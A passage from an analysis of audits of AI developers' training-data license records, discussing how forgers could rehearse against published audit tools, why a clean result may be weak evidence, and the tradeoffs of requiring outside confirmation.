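The developer's uncertainty about how it could be caught also helps the auditor. Shavit points out that the developer has to seal its records without knowing every test the auditor will use, and that the IAEA keeps some of its detection methods secret. An employee might also report fraud years later, with the sealed records as evidence.

Cankaya warns, however, that cheaters can rehearse in secret on a copy of the audit system and attempt only the tricks that work reliably. A developer that can run the auditor's published software on its own records could do the same. The 69% chance of detection in the table applies to a developer that spreads the library over 20 segments, but a developer that has done the calculation will spread it over two. For some lies, the chance of detection may be close to zero from the start, in which case a larger fine doesn't help.

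In those cases, a clean result is also almost no evidence that the developer is honest. Suppose one developer in ten has forged its licenses, an honest developer passes the audit 95% of the time, and a well-prepared forger passes 90% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the developer is a forger falls only from 10% to 9.5%. Readers who see "5% risk limit" on the certificate will probably believe the chance has fallen much further. If auditors confirmed licenses with outsiders and forgers passed only 5% of the time, a pass would lower the chance to 0.6%.

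It seems plausible that an audit would deter a developer from lying about things an outsider could contradict, such as a named publisher or a public web page. The deterrent is weak for lies about private archives, defunct suppliers or the material behind synthetic text. If an auditor confirms both kinds of record together, the claims that outsiders can't check will look better supported than they are. The auditor could separate the two by reporting how many of the sampled records someone other than the developer had confirmed.

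A stricter auditor could follow the election rule for missing ballots and treat every record that lacks outside confirmation as a violation. This would make the risk limit meaningful again, as long as the outsiders were honest. But to pass a 2% limit, a developer would need outside confirmation for more than 98% of its tokens, and an honest developer could fail because old websites had vanished and small suppliers had closed.
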